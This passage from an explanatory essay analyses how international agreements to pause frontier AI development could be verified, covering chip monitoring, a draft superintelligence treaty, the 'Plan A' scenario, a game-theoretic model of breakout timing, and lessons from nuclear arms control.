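| **AI chips** | They can count chips, which come from a few factories, but a chip alone does not show what its owner will do with it | Little from a count, much more from monitoring each chip's work |
| **Large data centres** | They can see the buildings and the power supply, but not the work inside | Companies' methods, customers' data and perhaps military work |
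| **Trained models** | Hardly, because a model is a file that people can copy and use for many purposes | The developer's most valuable secrets |

Vaynman and Volpe's study doesn't cover chips, because it leaves out components such as microprocessors. They say that most of the technologies they left out would count as widely used, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, and that no international agreement limits them. A treaty on chips would therefore have no precedent, though they note that states have had little reason to want limits on most components.

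Governments may also want to verify more than the amount of training. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists safety testing, evaluation results and how people use a finished model. Checking these requires closer inspection than counting chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) adds that negative claims are harder to prove than positive ones. A government can open its declared data centres to inspectors, but this does not prove that it has no others.

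### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable until developers know how to make superintelligence safe, which they think could take decades.

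The draft bans training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for those that take between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 10¹⁵ useful operations per second each, 16 chips would take about two years to reach the upper threshold but only about a week to reach the lower one. The cap would therefore help enforce the ban much more than the approval requirement.

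This rule partly solves the problem of telling uses apart. A thousand chips in an unregistered building would break the agreement whatever they were used for, so inspectors would not have to work out their purpose. Soviet missiles and space rockets also became distinguishable by location, though not by design. In the early 1960s, the two shared boosters and launch sites, but by the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets were on well-known launch pads. Vaynman and Volpe think this change, as well as better satellites, helped make the missile limits of 1972 possible.

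Inspectors would still have to know what the chips in the registered facilities were doing. Scher and colleagues expect them to need continuing physical access until engineers can build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips. They admit that this access could expose sensitive information. To find chips that companies had already bought, governments would combine sales records, intelligence, electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers.

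Better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, so the draft also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence. Governments would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. These checks are probably the weakest part of the verification plan, because a few people can improve an algorithm without a large building or an unusual amount of electricity.

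Scher and colleagues assume that Washington and Beijing will keep distrusting each other, so their proposed agreement would let each gather its own evidence of the other's compliance. They also assume that both will fear superintelligence enough to act together against anyone who tries to build it, first with sanctions and, if necessary, by disrupting the project. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

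### Plan A: a deal that is not meant to last for ever

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, a scenario the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the top human experts, and resume in 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal that would let both countries take the time they need to make AI safe without worrying that the other was racing ahead.

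According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, the deal would give the two governments joint control of the supply of new chips. They would also trace existing chips and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors could watch what the other was doing. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop. Companies would keep training models under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries would raise at the same time.

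The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. But *Additional research for Plan A* says that many in the team had different intuitions about secret projects, and that they remain substantially unsure of their modelling.

Plan A's supporters call it "trustless", meaning that it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat as much as it can. Part of China's reason to sign is competitive, because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties would still have to trust the first declarations of computing power, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. He adds that monitoring can show whether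 a state is complying but gives it no reason to keep accepting the terms after its leaders or the balance of power change.

Plan A takes seriously the danger that an AI deal would collapse. Astral Codex Ten cites the end of New START and the short life of the nuclear deal with Iran as reasons to expect that it eventually would. It concludes that the two countries should use the time while the deal lasts to make AI safe, and finish within a decade or two. The draft treaty could need its signatories to hold back for much longer.

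### Gan's clock: how long is there to respond?

Detecting a breach helps a country only if it can still respond. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a breakout in *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026). A breakout is a secret or sudden departure from agreed limits, meant to gain a decisive lead before the other side can respond. Gan examines how the time to respond changes during a pause.

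In his main example, two countries, one six months behind the other, stop making their AI more capable for 36 months. Both continue safety research and keep installing chips, so computing power doubles every six months. If the country that is behind secretly resumes work, it advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. Learning from the leader contributes less as the gap shrinks, so the last stretch depends on the country's own research. If it resumed at the start of the pause, it would therefore need 12 months to pass the leader, twice its original lag.

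A secret effort's own research becomes faster as its chips accumulate. The effort would need only 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two, even though neither country's known AI would have improved in the meantime.

Gan then asks whether the two countries could afford enough monitoring to deter a breakout. He gives both of them these payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff to a country |
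|---|---|
| Both keep the pause | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 0.6 |

Suppose monitoring would discover a secret effort at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the cheater needs *w* months to succeed. The chance that it escapes discovery is then *e*⁻ᵐʷ. If the other side discovers it in time, both race and the cheater gets 1.0. Cheating does not pay when

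3.2*e*⁻ᵐʷ + 1.0(1 − *e*⁻ᵐʷ) ≤ 2.5,

which means that *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. If the time to respond halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring.

Monitoring that makes *m* discoveries a month costs each country 27*m*, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from a pause over a race. The highest rate they will accept is therefore 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 discoveries a month. At that rate, monitoring can deter a breakout only if the breakout takes at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If a breakout takes less time, enough monitoring to deter it would cost more than the agreement is worth.

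| Month of the pause | Months a breakout would take | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Payoff from the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The time needed for a breakout falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. Until then, Gan calls cooperation supportable, meaning both countries can do at least as well by joining and complying as by refusing or cheating. By month 24, the pause is worth only 0.70 after the cost of monitoring, while racing is worth 1.0, so both countries would rather race.

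Small changes in the example move the date a long way:

| Change to the example | Shortest breakout time that still allows cooperation | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Both do the same amount of safety research and verify it | 5.44 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| Restarting after a discovery takes one month | 7.89 months | 14.8 |
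| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | None |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worth paying for. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation does not fail at month 31.8, because the pause has only 4.2 months left by then and would end on schedule before a breakout could succeed. The model no longer applies at that point. If the cost doubles, cooperation would require a breakout to take nearly 14 months, but even on the first day it takes only 12.

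### How much weight can the example bear?

These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and took much of the rest, including the follower's lag, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, and says he checked all its output himself. The model is more useful for finding the direction of each change's effect than for estimating how long a treaty would last.

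It also leaves out the harm to a country's security when monitoring exposes its secrets, since the 27*m* covers only the resources that monitoring uses up. Including that harm would raise the cost of monitoring and bring the date forward. Doubling the cost is enough to prevent an agreement, so the omission could easily change the result.

Deterrence is also a modest standard here, since it requires only that cheating be unprofitable on average. At the minimum level of monitoring that achieves this, a breakout still has a 68 per cent chance of succeeding. A frightened government would probably want better odds. To cut the chance to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, *m* would have to be ln(10)/12, or about 0.19, which is roughly three and a half times the level either country would pay for.

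A greater danger does not always make agreement easier, because the shared fear that leads rivals to negotiate can also weaken the threat that deters them from cheating. In the scenario from which Gan takes his risk estimates, a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that discovered cheating at that point would prefer to keep waiting, so its threat to race would not be believable and no amount of monitoring would deter a breakout. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to be believable, but cooperation can then be sustained only until month 10.4.

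Plan A's five-year pause is much longer than the one in Gan's main example. It would also leave the two countries closer to equal, since both would work under the same ceiling. Between equals, a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, so whether cooperation can last depends on how big a lead is decisive. Cooperation can be sustained until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, but it never begins if six months' worth is enough.

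Gan assumes a cheater can restart its whole research programme with a growing stock of chips, whereas under Plan A auditors would watch nearly all the chips. This helps explain why the AI Futures Project expects a breakout to take more than a decade. That longer estimate is reasonable only if the auditors can tell what the chips are doing.

Gan's result also suggests limiting the number of chips, because in his model the time to respond stops shrinking if computing power stops growing. If computing power instead doubles every three months, the last supportable month falls from 18.9 to 10.9. One participant in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred a version of Plan A that heavily restricts the supply of chips, and thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. The restriction would also limit the AI that people already use, because it runs on the same chips.

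### What carries over from nuclear arms control

Nuclear technology is dual-use too. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and the US State Department concluded in 1968 that the countries with the most developed peaceful programmes would be closest to having a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of that year let states run such plants if the International Atomic Energy Agency could inspect them. AI chips could play a similar role to enriched uranium, since a large AI project needs many of them and few factories can make them.

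An AI agreement would also need to allow time to respond to violations. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, which treated gathering evidence, judging how much a violation mattered and having time to respond as separate tasks. By that standard, verifying an AI agreement would require detecting a hidden effort large enough to matter while there was still time to respond, but not finding every hidden chip.

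The comparison with nuclear agreements starts to fail over inspections. Vaynman and Volpe think states could accept nuclear inspectors because nuclear plants stand apart from most other military and economic activity. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal civilian nuclear technology, but they did not mention any wider military danger. A data centre might serve a bank, a hospital and an army on the same day, so it is more like the Space Shuttle, which flew both civilian and military missions, than a reactor. Plan A would try to recreate the isolation of nuclear plants by moving chips to special sites. But each government would then have to let its rival's auditors near its military AI or keep that AI elsewhere, and keeping it elsewhere would leave a gap in the agreement.

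Progress in computing also weakens a limit on AI much faster than a limit on nuclear material. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same, but better chips and algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed to train a model of a given ability. Astral Codex Ten predicts that university-grade equipment may eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and says that no deal could work without trust after that. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could also confirm that a missile was gone by watching its destruction, whereas watching someone delete a model doesn't show that no copies remain.

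Finally, the nuclear negotiators knew roughly what an extra missile could do, so they could judge how much a few hidden ones would matter. Nobody knows whether a secret six-month lead in AI would matter as little as a few extra warheads or as much as having the only bomb in the world. Gan assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes it. Yet in his simulation, the leader still reaches the highest level of AI first even if it waits out the whole pause after an early breakout. His dates therefore depend on the assumption that a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

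### Would a halt end the competition?

A halt could stop a race to train more capable models, as the Washington treaty stopped a race in battleships. The rivalry would continue, but neither the draft treaty nor Plan A depends on ending it. The competition would probably move elsewhere. Plan A expects AI to make both economies grow extremely fast, and Astral Codex Ten points out that this could start another arms race. If the two economies started equal and the American one grew by 150 per cent a year while the Chinese one grew by 100 per cent, the American economy would be about nine times the size of the Chinese one after ten years. Plan A would confine this growth to special economic zones that every party can monitor, so the limit on AI would require a second, much wider limit.

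Even the original limits would need constant attention. As algorithms improved, training runs of the size permitted by the draft treaty would produce better models, so the council in charge would have to keep lowering the thresholds or accept slow progress towards what it was trying to prevent. As the pause in Gan's example went on, the countries would have to detect cheating sooner, make monitoring cheaper or restart early. By contrast, inspections under the INF Treaty could end some years after the missiles were gone. A halt in AI would depend on the continuing joint work that the foundation view describes, even if supporters of the halt mainly wanted it to end a race.

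That makes Plan A's lack of a decision procedure a serious problem. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has plenty of detail on how each side could see the other's computing power, and how each could destroy it if it accepted losing its own, but very little on how the two would make decisions. They would have to decide when models were safe enough to raise the ceiling, and whether 2,000 missing chips were a clerical error or a secret project. The draft treaty leaves such questions to an executive council that begins with only two members, the United States and China, so either could probably block a decision it disliked.

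The council would also have to work faster than its Cold War predecessors. The ABM Treaty survived years of argument over the Krasnoyarsk radar, but in Gan's main example, a government two years into the pause would have less than six months to discover a breakout, accept the evidence and restart its own programme.
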